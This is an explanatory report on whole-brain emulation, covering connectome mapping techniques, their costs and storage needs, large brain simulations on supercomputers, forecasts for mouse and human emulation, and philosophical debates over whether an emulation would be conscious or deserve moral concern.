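The method also allows researchers to label molecules, about which electron microscopy reveals very little. E11 Bio, the non-profit research organisation where Payne works, says it can detect more than 20 different labels in the same tissue, including markers for cell types and ion channels.

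E11 Bio developed the second advance, protein barcodes. It genetically alters neurons so that each makes a random combination of 18 proteins, which show up as colours under the microscope. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. If the tracing software loses an axon and finds a loose fragment further along, matching barcodes suggest that the two belong to the same neuron, so nobody has to inspect the gap by eye. A mouse brain would still have about 270 neurons for every barcode, so the software would also have to consider each fragment's location. E11 Bio hopes to reach millions or even billions of combinations.

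So far E11 Bio has demonstrated the barcodes in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Payne planned to increase the imaged volume roughly tenfold each year and reach a whole mouse brain in five years. Five tenfold increases ending at the mouse brain's 500 cubic millimetres would start from 0.005 cubic millimetres, a cube less than a fifth of a millimetre wide.

The last advance is PATHFINDER, tracing software from Google Research that Schons says can correct about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of a person's work, the total is about 3,700 person-years, less than 4% of Wellcome's figure. But at the $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year implied by Wellcome's estimates, correction would still cost $260–780 million. That is several times the whole project's budget, so barcodes would have to eliminate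 most of the remaining work.

All three methods work on small samples. Zanichelli and colleagues think that better software has made it affordable to reconstruct volumes of about a cubic millimetre, such as the MICrONS block of mouse visual cortex. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of a mouse brain. The $100 million figure is a plausible target, and it is close to Wellcome's estimate if costs fall a hundredfold, as Payne predicts. But nobody has yet combined the three methods and run them on even 1% of a mouse brain, so the figure is not based on experience.

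### How much of a human brain has been mapped

In 2021, Google Research and collaborators at Harvard mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The 2025 field report gives this as 0.00007% of the brain in one place and 0.000001% in another. For a brain of 1,200,000 cubic millimetres, the correct figure is 0.000083%, so the first is about right for a slightly larger brain and the second is about 80 times too small. Somebody apparently rounded the fraction, 0.00000083, to 0.000001 and added a percent sign.

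The finished portion is even smaller, because people have fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons. That is about one for every 830 million neurons in a human brain.

Storing the images is also a serious problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes. At one byte per cube, images of a mouse brain take up 500 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and those of a human brain 1.2 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). Using two bytes doubles both figures, which probably explains why Wellcome gives 500 petabytes for the mouse and Zanichelli and colleagues give about twice as much. For a human brain, Google Research estimates up to one zettabyte, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

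Payne says keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times Schons' budget for the entire map. A cheap project would therefore have to process the images as they arrive and keep only a compressed version. Zanichelli and colleagues report compression of up to 128-fold, which would reduce an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) to about eight petabytes. But nobody could then go back to the original images to look for something the software had missed.

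### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team reported simulating the entire cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model covers 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to Neulite's *Publication*, on the team's software site. The model omits the rest of the mouse's brain, which has some 60 million neurons.

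Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each simulated neuron has hundreds of compartments. The computer took 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, whereas simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The team based its neurons on the Allen Institute's measurements of real cells, and the links between regions on the institute's atlas of connections. The atlas shows where fibres from each region go but not which neuron connects to which, so software had to generate the individual connections, much as Blue Brain's did.

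The published results are mainly about speed and size. An animation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, with no task to perform. Arkhipov said the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He also warned that getting a model this large to run doesn't make it accurate or complete. He thinks Fugaku is large enough to hold a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons.

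### Human-scale networks

JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, became well known for a human-scale simulation that researchers had only projected. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that a team had shown JUPITER could run a network matching the human cortex's 20 billion neurons. In the underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), the largest network that was run had 230 million neurons, about 1% of that number. It ran on an Italian machine called Leonardo.

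To estimate what larger machines could do, Golosio and colleagues had four processors build their share of a network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This measures how much memory the network needs and how long it takes to build, without simulating any activity. They concluded that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Each neuron in the test network receives 11,250 connections from randomly chosen neurons, so the experiment tests the software and has almost nothing to do with how a brain is wired.

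Two Chinese teams have run simulations of 86 billion neurons. A Fudan University team did so in 2024 on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, it simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real-time speed, which would have taken ten hours. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the K computer, an older Japanese machine, ran 2,482 times slower than real time with only 1.86 billion neurons.

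In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* that they had run a larger network, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | About 560 | MRI scan of one researcher |
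| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | About 2,900 | Atlas of connections between regions |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 11,250 | Random |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | About 1,160 | MRI scans |

Feng and colleagues used MRI to divide the brain into 19,968 blocks and estimate how strongly each block connects to the others. Each block in the cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons. Within these limits, the program sets the connections and their strengths and delays at random. The neurons are modeled as leaky integrate-and-fire points, and the connections never change.

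The program saves memory by regenerating synapses when they are needed instead of storing them. Whenever a neuron spikes, the program restarts a random-number generator from the same value, which reproduces that neuron's list of targets and connection strengths. Because these connections are random, the model contains little information about any real brain. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

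The method works only because a random-number generator produced the wiring, so the 100 trillion synapses contain very little information. No short formula produces a real connectome, so it would have to be stored, and a model that learns would also have to store the changes. A measured human brain with the same number of synapses would therefore be much harder to run.

Feng and colleagues compared activity in normal and epileptic versions of the network and described the epileptic one as more irregular and clustered, but they did not test either against recordings from people. Most of their results concern how efficiently the software uses the machine. The software performed about 24 quadrillion operations a second, roughly 1% of the processors' theoretical maximum. Brain simulations rarely get close to that maximum because so much of the processors' work is moving data. The average message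 in this simulation was 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

Existing hardware could store a simple model of the mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such a model would need one or two terabytes of memory. The largest graphics processor they consider holds 288 gigabytes, so four to eight of them would be enough, though exchanging spikes between processors could still slow the model down. A human brain model with the same memory per neuron would need 4,500 to 9,000 of these processors, which a large data centre could hold.

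### Why nobody can record every neuron in a mammal

Researchers can film about a million neurons in the mouse cortex at once, or 1.4% of those in its whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to see 100 million within a decade, more than a mouse has, but they say that recording a whole mammalian brain at this level will probably stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

Brain tissue scatters light, which makes neurons deep in a large brain hard to image. A larval zebrafish's brain is transparent and only a quarter of a millimetre thick, but a mouse's is opaque and several millimetres thick, and the usual microscopes cannot pick out single neurons deeper than about a millimetre. Imaging is also slow, even in the fish, where films of most of the brain capture only about one image a second. A method that measures voltage directly has managed over 200 images a second, but for only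 a quarter to a third of the neurons, and in a single fish.

Electrodes are fast enough and can reach deep into the brain, but they take up space. Neuropixels, a widely used type of probe, has a shaft about 70 microns wide and 24 thick. If each probe could record 1,000 neurons along five millimetres of its length, which is a generous assumption, recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would take 70,000 probes. Their combined volume would be nearly 590 cubic millimetres, more than that of the brain.

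The prospects are even worse for humans. Surgeons can place electrodes only where a patient's treatment requires them, so the recordings cover very small areas.

Mapping doesn't face the same limits, because researchers can cut, swell, stain and image preserved tissue over years, which they can't do with a living brain. More machines will speed this up. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect connectomes of large brains to arrive long before complete recordings. They propose that researchers first study worms, fish and flies, where they can both map the wiring and record or stimulate most of the neurons, and learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers would then apply the same rules to a mouse or human map and check the results against whatever recordings exist.

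This plan is sensible and may be the only one available, but it depends on a kind of prediction that still fails in the worm, the simplest case. Randi's team could not reproduce the worm's measured responses well even after choosing the best strength for every connection. Rules learned in a fly might also not hold for the mammalian cortex, where experience shapes much more of the wiring.

### Preserved human brains

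The first human brain that anyone tries to emulate will almost certainly be a preserved one, since mapping destroys the tissue. Some people hope to have their own brains preserved at death and kept until the technology exists. Researchers can't record from or stimulate a preserved brain, so they would have to infer everything about how it worked, including what the person remembered, from its structure.

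Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain emulation in *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that the brain keeps lasting memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but respondents did not agree on which physical details matter. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could in principle read a memory from a static snapshot of a brain was around 40%. The median for building a working emulation from a preserved brain was about the same.

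The 40% estimate is for what is possible in theory with a very well preserved brain, not for preservation as practised today. It is also an opinion, because nobody has tested the question in any animal, even with the trained worms that Kaufman proposed. Still, the researchers as a group neither dismissed the idea nor endorsed it. Most of them believe that memories are physical structures, but many doubt that a map would capture enough of that structure.

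### The current forecasts

Forecasters since 2023 have been predicting quite different things:

| Forecaster | What is supposed to exist | Date | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | A mouse connectome | 2033 to 2038, as a goal | Review of the methods and expert views | Funds this research |
| Payne, 2024 | A mouse connectome | About the end of 2029 | Planned tenfold growth each year | Develops the barcodes and is seeking partners |
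| Schons | A human emulation | The next few decades | Falling costs and more than 50 interviews | Led the field report, which aims to attract talent |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Zebrafish and fruit fly emulations | 2029 to 2034 | Scientists' estimates | Builds brain maps and models |
| Survey of neuroscientists, 2025 | Emulations of a worm, a mouse and a human | 2045, 2065 and 2125 | Median opinion | Its organisers work on or promote brain preservation |

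The Allen Institute agrees with Schons that a human emulation is probably a few decades away, but the two forecasts are not independent, because Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, is one of the field report's five authors. Eon Systems, the company behind the embodied fly, has presented emulating a mouse as mainly a matter of scale. It wants to build a mouse emulation, so it has an interest in that view.

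Some of the forecasts differ only because they predict different things. Payne's forecast of a mouse map in 2029 and the survey's forecast of a mouse emulation in 2065 could both be right. Biologists have had a map of the worm for forty years without producing an emulation, so a 36-year gap would not be unusual.

Different assumptions about funding explain another part of the gap between the dates. Payne and Schons describe how fast the work could go if it were funded and the methods kept improving. Neuroscientists answering a survey are more likely to allow for years without funding. Wellcome's date is a goal for funders, and in 2024 Wellcome awarded a grant for work towards complete maps of vertebrate and mammalian brains.

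The disagreement about small animals is harder to explain. The Allen Institute expects emulations of the fly and the larval fish by 2034 at the latest, while the median forecast among neuroscientists in the survey was 2045 for a worm with 300 neurons. The two groups probably mean different things by "emulation", since neither computing power nor the cost of a map can explain the gap. Someone who requires an emulated worm to learn, respond to peptides and behave like a particular animal will choose a later date than someone who would accept a model that reproduces the worm's main behaviours.

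The human dates have the weakest support. They assume that researchers will learn to infer function from structure, and progress on that problem has no trend to extrapolate, unlike the price of a map or the size of a computer. Payne's forecast is much easier to check. If E11 Bio is on schedule, it should be imaging about half a cubic millimetre of barcoded mouse brain by the end of 2026, and five cubic millimetres a year later.

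## What emulation implies for digital minds

Building a faithful copy of a brain in a computer wouldn't settle whether the copy has experiences. A person who tastes sugar reacts to it and also feels something, but it is easy to imagine a machine that reacts the same way and feels nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine is possible. Much of the disagreement is about whether a copy must share a brain's behaviour, its internal causal processes or its living tissue to be conscious.

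### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He defends a principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same kind of experiences, whatever it is made of.

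A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. This is close to the 2008 roadmap's strict definition of an emulation. If Chalmers is right, an emulation that meets that definition in enough detail has the same experiences as the original. He requires enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks neuron-level detail is probably sufficient.

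He supposes that the principle is false and follows the consequences:

1. There could then be a silicon system, which he calls Robot, with the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience at all.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain carries on as before.
3. They replace a second neuron, then a third, until only chips are left. The person's behaviour never changes, and the final system is a copy of Robot.
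4. Somewhere along the way, experience has disappeared, either suddenly or gradually.
5. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
6. If it faded, there is a halfway case, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He reasons perfectly well and is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
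7. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so experience probably doesn't disappear, and Robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument, not a proof. He accepts that Joe is logically possible but doubts that such beings occur in nature. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

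The philosopher John Searle imagined the halfway case differently. His patient knows that he is going blind and wants to shout it, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to the new thought that he is going blind, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and the chips do only what the missing neurons did.

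A second argument addresses the possibility that the silicon copy has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. If the brain were replaced a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps would have to make a noticeable difference. Suppose the silicon version of that tenth were installed in the person's head as a backup circuit, with a switch. Flipping the switch would turn red into blue and back again, but the person would never notice because both circuits do the same job, which Chalmers finds absurd.

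Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks introspection could well miss a real change in experience, because noticing is something the brain does and the thought experiment guarantees that the brain's processing continues as before. Dietrich (1998) also argues that the dancing-qualia argument has a gap that nobody can close. Chalmers warns that if such changes can go unnoticed, our experiences may be flipping all the time, since molecules in our brains are constantly changing. This makes his critics' position uncomfortable but doesn't refute it. His fading-qualia and dancing-qualia arguments both assume that a rational person's judgements about experience can't be completely disconnected from the experience itself.

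They also require a chip that can perform all of a neuron's functions. The worm's neuron RID affects other cells by releasing peptides, so a chip in its place would have to release them too, or produce the same effects in another way. Chalmers says that if no chip could do this, his principle would still hold, because there would be no silicon copy with the same organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. So the principle alone does not show that conscious computers are possible.

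### Searle's simulated storm

Searle had a simpler objection to the whole idea. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a real mind from a simulated brain. He thought brains produce consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food. (Searle's "simulation" includes what Zanichelli and colleagues call emulation.)

But simulating some processes does carry them out. A program that emulates a pocket calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player plays real chess. Addition depends only on going through the right steps, unlike wetness, which depends on water. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition, so the storm doesn't help to decide the question. Gradual replacement does raise a difficulty for Searle. If consciousness is like wetness, it should fade as the neurons are replaced,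 and he has to accept that the person would end up like either Joe or the patient who can't control his own voice.

Searle also argued that a chip runs a particular program only because people interpret it that way, whereas a brain's workings don't depend on anyone's interpretation. Chalmers's definition is a partial answer, because it requires physical parts whose states depend on each other in the specified way, including in situations that never arise, and an arbitrary lump of matter doesn't meet that condition.

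### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system influence each other. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures roughly how much of the system's influence over its own states is lost if you cut the system at its weakest point. If signals run in only one direction, Φ is zero. In the three-neuron animal, for example, A affects B and B affects C, but no signals return. A connection from C to A would close the loop and could make Φ greater than zero.

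In integrated information theory, only physical causes count, not the connections described in a program. An ordinary computer's processors fetch numbers from memory, change them and put them back, and its transistors have the same wiring whether it runs a brain emulation or a spreadsheet. Tononi and Christof Koch, the theory's best-known defender, therefore expect a conventional computer to have almost no integrated information as a whole, even while it runs a perfect emulation of a conscious person. The same emulation might be conscious on special hardware in which every neuron has its own circuit, physically connected to the others as in the brain.

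This conflicts with one step of Chalmers's argument. A defender of the theory can accept that Robot is conscious, provided its chips have the same physical loops as the neurons. But Chalmers then imagines replacing the chips with tiny people, each doing one neuron's job. They gradually combine their jobs until one person does everything and keeps written records of each neuron's state, much as an ordinary computer runs a network. On Tononi's theory, consciousness must disappear as the jobs are combined, so the theory faces the problem of Joe again.

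Its defenders accept that consequence, since they already hold that intelligent behaviour and consciousness can each exist without the other. This makes the theory hard to test. Adrien Doerig and his colleagues pointed out in 2019 that for any network with loops, one could in principle build a one-way network that gives the same outputs. Under the theory, only the network with loops is conscious, but no experiment based on what the two networks do or report could detect that difference. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, though others thought the label unfair. It would be unwise to base a judgement about emulations on this theory alone, or to ignore it.

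### Consciousness and living cells

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, and Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, both suspect that consciousness depends on being alive. Seth starts from the brain's most basic job, keeping the body's temperature, chemistry and energy within the limits of survival. He thinks emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation, and that it extends down to single cells, which constantly spend energy to rebuild themselves. Godfrey-Smith also points to the large-scale electrical rhythms of living brains. Some of their effects don't pass through synapses, and a computer can calculate the rhythms without physically having them.

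The 2026 whole-cell simulation of Syn3A tracks the cell's ATP, but the graphics processors running it don't use ATP, and no organism starves when the program stops. If experience depends on actual metabolism, then even a very accurate simulated metabolism would not give an emulated brain experience.

Chalmers's supporters can ask what metabolism contributes apart from its effects on how neurons behave. If it contributes nothing else, a good enough emulation already includes those effects. If it does contribute something else, surgeons could remove it neuron by neuron without changing anything the person says or thinks, as in Joe's case. Seth and Godfrey-Smith can answer that this thought experiment assumes too much, because a device that did everything a living neuron does might have to be very similar to one. Their reply is fair, and it makes part of the dispute an empirical question about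 how much detail matters.

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum criticises whole-brain emulation as a route to advanced AI or immortality. He argues that if the properties that matter for a mind lie below the level of the neuron, researchers will have to know and scan much more, and emulation is much further away. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written extensively about a society of emulations, replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that every discussion he has seen in over thirty years has considered how much detail inside neurons to copy. Hanson is right about the history, but needing more detail would still make emulation harder, as Mandelbaum argues. On the 2008 roadmap's slow trend for hardware, having to track small molecules as well would delay affordable hardware by 45 years.

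### What a copy would need on each view

Whether a functional model with perfect outputs could be conscious, despite its different inner workings, depends on the theory:

| View | What the copy must share with a brain | Fitted model with perfect outputs | Faithful emulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is enough | Inputs and outputs | Conscious | Conscious |
| Global workspace theory | A way of sharing information widely | Conscious only if it has one | Conscious |
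| Chalmers | Internal causes in fine detail | No guarantee | Conscious |
| Searle | The biological powers that cause consciousness | No reason to think so | No reason to think so |
| Integrated information theory | Physical causal loops | Almost none, on an ordinary computer | Almost none |
| Seth and Godfrey-Smith | Probably life itself | Probably not conscious | Probably not conscious |

(The last two columns assume that the original brain was conscious.)

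In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel explains the second row. According to global workspace theory, the mind has many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and a thought becomes conscious when it is available to many of them at once. On the simplest version of the theory, a self-driving car with several sensors, several outputs, a memory and a central hub connecting them would be conscious. Even if the theory is correct for humans and other vertebrates, Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can know it holds for machines, because vertebrates are a narrow basis for a universal law.

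Schwitzgebel also gives a good reason to be wary of fitted models. A zoo animal with black and white stripes is normally a zebra, but if the zookeepers care only about appearances, it might be a painted mule. Likewise, human-like conversation is normally evidence of a conscious speaker, but it is much weaker evidence when it comes from a machine trained to reproduce human text. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Schwitzgebel concludes from this only that the evidence for consciousness is weaker, not that the machine isn't conscious.

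The same reasoning applies to some models built from real wiring. The Hiroshima team's simulated worm backed away from a poke because their algorithm kept the connection strengths that made it do so, so we can't infer from its retreat whether the poke hurts. It would be more interesting if a worm model retreated without having been selected for that behavior.

### Whether the person would survive

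An emulation could be conscious without being the person whose brain it copied. Suppose a laboratory scans a woman's brain, destroying it, and starts two emulations from the scan. Each remembers her childhood and believes that it is her. Because they are two individuals, they can't both be her, and neither has a better claim than the other.

Some philosophers conclude that survival requires the same brain or body, so each emulation is a new person with the original person's memories. Others follow Derek Parfit, who argued that people should care about whether someone continues their memories, character and plans, rather than about strict identity. If one person is emulated twice, both emulations continue them. Gradual replacement of the brain feels safer than scanning because it has no moment at which the person stops existing, even though the final machine might be the same. Asking the emulations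 whether they are the original person won't help, since they would give the same answer whether or not that person had survived.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, compares the scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He also points out that copies would raise legal problems, such as whether both copies are bound by a contract or a marriage, and how to stop people from copying themselves to win elections. Death would also become a matter of degree, since an emulation restored from a backup might lose only its last few days.

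### Treating an emulation like the original

Sandberg says he began to think about the ethics one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised he was also deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals: people should assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the real one, and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. Sandberg doesn't claim to know that software can suffer, and he expects neither agreement nor easy proof, so he favors caution. Experimenters might give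 emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the parts of the brain that produce pain.

Leaving out those parts works well for some experiments but is useless for others, such as testing a new painkiller. It also makes the emulation less faithful, and the principle gives little guidance about unfaithful emulations, though it is simple to apply to faithful ones. A model that copies a mouse's wiring but has no neuromodulators and can't learn may lack much of what makes injury matter to a mouse.

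Sandberg hopes that human emulations will eventually provide better evidence, because people could ask one whether it is conscious or in pain. But the answer would be less informative than it sounds, because a faithful copy of someone who would say "yes" would also say "yes", whether Chalmers or Searle is right. A "no" would be surprising, but it might only mean that the copy was inaccurate.

Early scans of human brains might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations. Sandberg reasons that if doctors must not switch off life support for a patient in that condition, laboratories must not switch off the emulation either. Laboratories could then end up with many such patients and no prospect of a cure. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) argues that ethicists have paid too little attention to how vulnerable conscious emulations would probably be. For example, an emulation would depend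 on the computer's owner to keep it running and not to alter it.

Many philosophers see no reason to care less about a mind because someone built it. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, an essay on Bostrom's website, includes the principle that a being's moral status doesn't depend on how it came into existence. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that an AI should have the same rights as a human if the two don't differ in any way that matters morally. That leaves open the hard question of whether an emulation does differ in such a way, as it would if Seth is right about living cells.

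### Birch's precautionary approach

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch tries to guide decisions without settling these arguments. He defines a sentient being as one that can have experiences that feel good or bad, and sorts uncertain cases into two categories. A system is a sentience candidate if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to show what might harm the system and what precautions would help. A system is an investigation priority if it falls short of that standard but might meet it after more research, and might need protection if it did. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates and roundworms as investigation priorities.

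When a system is a candidate, people whose decisions affect it must consider precautions proportionate to the risk. Birch wants citizens' assemblies to judge which precautions are proportionate after hearing from experts. They would ask whether a proposed measure is acceptable in principle, whether it does enough, whether it goes further than necessary and whether it is consistent with how society treats similar cases.

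Birch proposes that a neuron-by-neuron emulation of a sentience candidate's brain is itself a candidate if it shows the same pattern of behaviour that qualified the animal. This is stricter than Sandberg's principle, which doesn't require the emulation to show that behaviour first. Birch also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the animal is more likely to be sentient than its emulation.

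Birch thinks emulations have one big advantage over language models as evidence of feeling. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text how people describe feelings and which descriptions others believe, so it can produce convincing signs of feeling without having any. Birch calls this the gaming problem. He thinks neuron-by-neuron emulations avoid it, so people can take their behaviour as seriously as the animal's. But this applies only to behaviour that the copied neurons produce, and they don't produce the walk of Eon's fly.

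Birch's own interest in the subject shows how easily this can mislead people. According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog summary of his book, artificial sentience began to seem like a real possibility to him when he learned that someone had put OpenWorm's network into a Lego robot. The robot's behaviour was poor evidence that the model worked like a worm, let alone that it felt anything.

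Birch opposes a ban on brain emulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. Birch takes the proposal seriously but thinks it would cover either far too little research or far too much, depending on what "knowingly" means. He also thinks it is inconsistent to ban emulations that might suffer while allowing experiments on animals that almost certainly do, especially as emulations could replace some of those experiments. He prefers licences and codes of practice, and wants governments to prepare them before the technology seems to require them.

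### Could the simulated flies of 2026 suffer?

When programmers connected the male fly's connectome to video games in September 2026, some people were uneasy. Mineault reports that one Reddit user suggested the virtual fly was being tortured. Mineault answered that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

By Birch's test, none of the simulated flies described so far comes close to being a sentience candidate. The signs he accepts include sophisticated learning, attention, working memory and planning. Eon's fly can't learn. In the Doom demo, the dopamine pulse that follows damage only makes some cells fire, unless the program also has a way to learn from it. Calling this torture would require believing that activity in those cells feels bad regardless of its effect on the rest of the system.

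Mineault's conclusion is therefore very probably right, but he states it with more certainty than the evidence allows, because nobody knows which of the features missing from these models matter for experience. That doubt will become harder to dismiss if someone builds a simulated fly that learns from injury, protects a damaged leg and weighs food against danger without being trained to imitate those behaviours. Any mistake about whether it has experiences would also multiply quickly, since anyone could run a million copies.

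Philosophers and scientists are still arguing about whether any software could be sentient. The journal *Animal Sentience* published Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* in 2025 and a series of replies in 2026. Lori Marino's reply is titled "AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient". Another, by Mads Hansen and Christoffer Lundbak Olesen, is about self-maintenance, the feature of living things that Seth emphasises.

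### Machine learning as the faster route

Copied brains may not be the first digital minds. According to an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, whole-brain emulation is likely to be possible at some point, but it is plausible that AI systems not modelled on brains will arrive earlier and prevent an age of emulations. Machine learning systems can clearly be developed faster, because their developers don't have to map a brain or work out how its parts behave.

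This is a strong argument about which technology will produce very capable machines first, but it shows which will produce minds first only if consciousness doesn't require brain-like detail. Birch takes seriously the view that a few large-scale features, such as a global workspace, might be enough. If so, engineers could build those features into an AI system, or training could produce them by accident, without a connectome. If Chalmers's principle holds only for much finer detail, and coarser similarities count for nothing, a more capable chatbot may be no closer to having experiences, and digital minds would have to wait for emulation. If consciousness requires living cells, neither machine learning nor emulation would produce it. So if digital minds do come soon, they will most likely come from machine learning, but they will come soon only if large-scale features are enough for consciousness.

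It is hard to judge whether today's language models are conscious. Schwitzgebel reports that the large majority of experts on consciousness think the early ones, which were trained only to continue human text, were not. Newer models also learn from feedback on whether their answers are right or useful, which makes them less purely imitative, but he still thinks scepticism is justified. Birch has become slightly less dismissive and now considers it possible that the best way to imitate a helpful human is to develop some of the same internal mechanisms. In ordinary use, language models have fixed connections, as the fly models do, but Birch doesn't think this rules out sentience.

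Small animals might be an exception to this order. An emulated insect would do worse than a chatbot on an exam, but Birch thinks it might recreate more of the brain dynamics that matter for feeling. If the Allen Institute is right that a fly emulation could exist by 2034, that emulation might be the first program with a serious claim to feel anything.

Emulation research could also help people assess other AI systems. Birch recommends looking inside an AI for what he calls deep computational markers, internal processes linked to consciousness that the system can't fake by saying the right things. At present, people have to take these markers from disputed theories. With a good emulation of an animal, researchers could search for them directly. For example, they could switch off one group of neurons after another in the emulated fly to find out which processes it needs to weigh food against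 injury. They could then confirm the result in real flies and look for similar processes in an AI model.

That would give researchers a better list of what to look for, but they still wouldn't know whether the hardware matters. If they ran the same fly emulation on an ordinary computer and on chips physically wired like the fly's brain, both versions would behave identically. Chalmers and Tononi would still disagree about whether the version on the ordinary computer was conscious.
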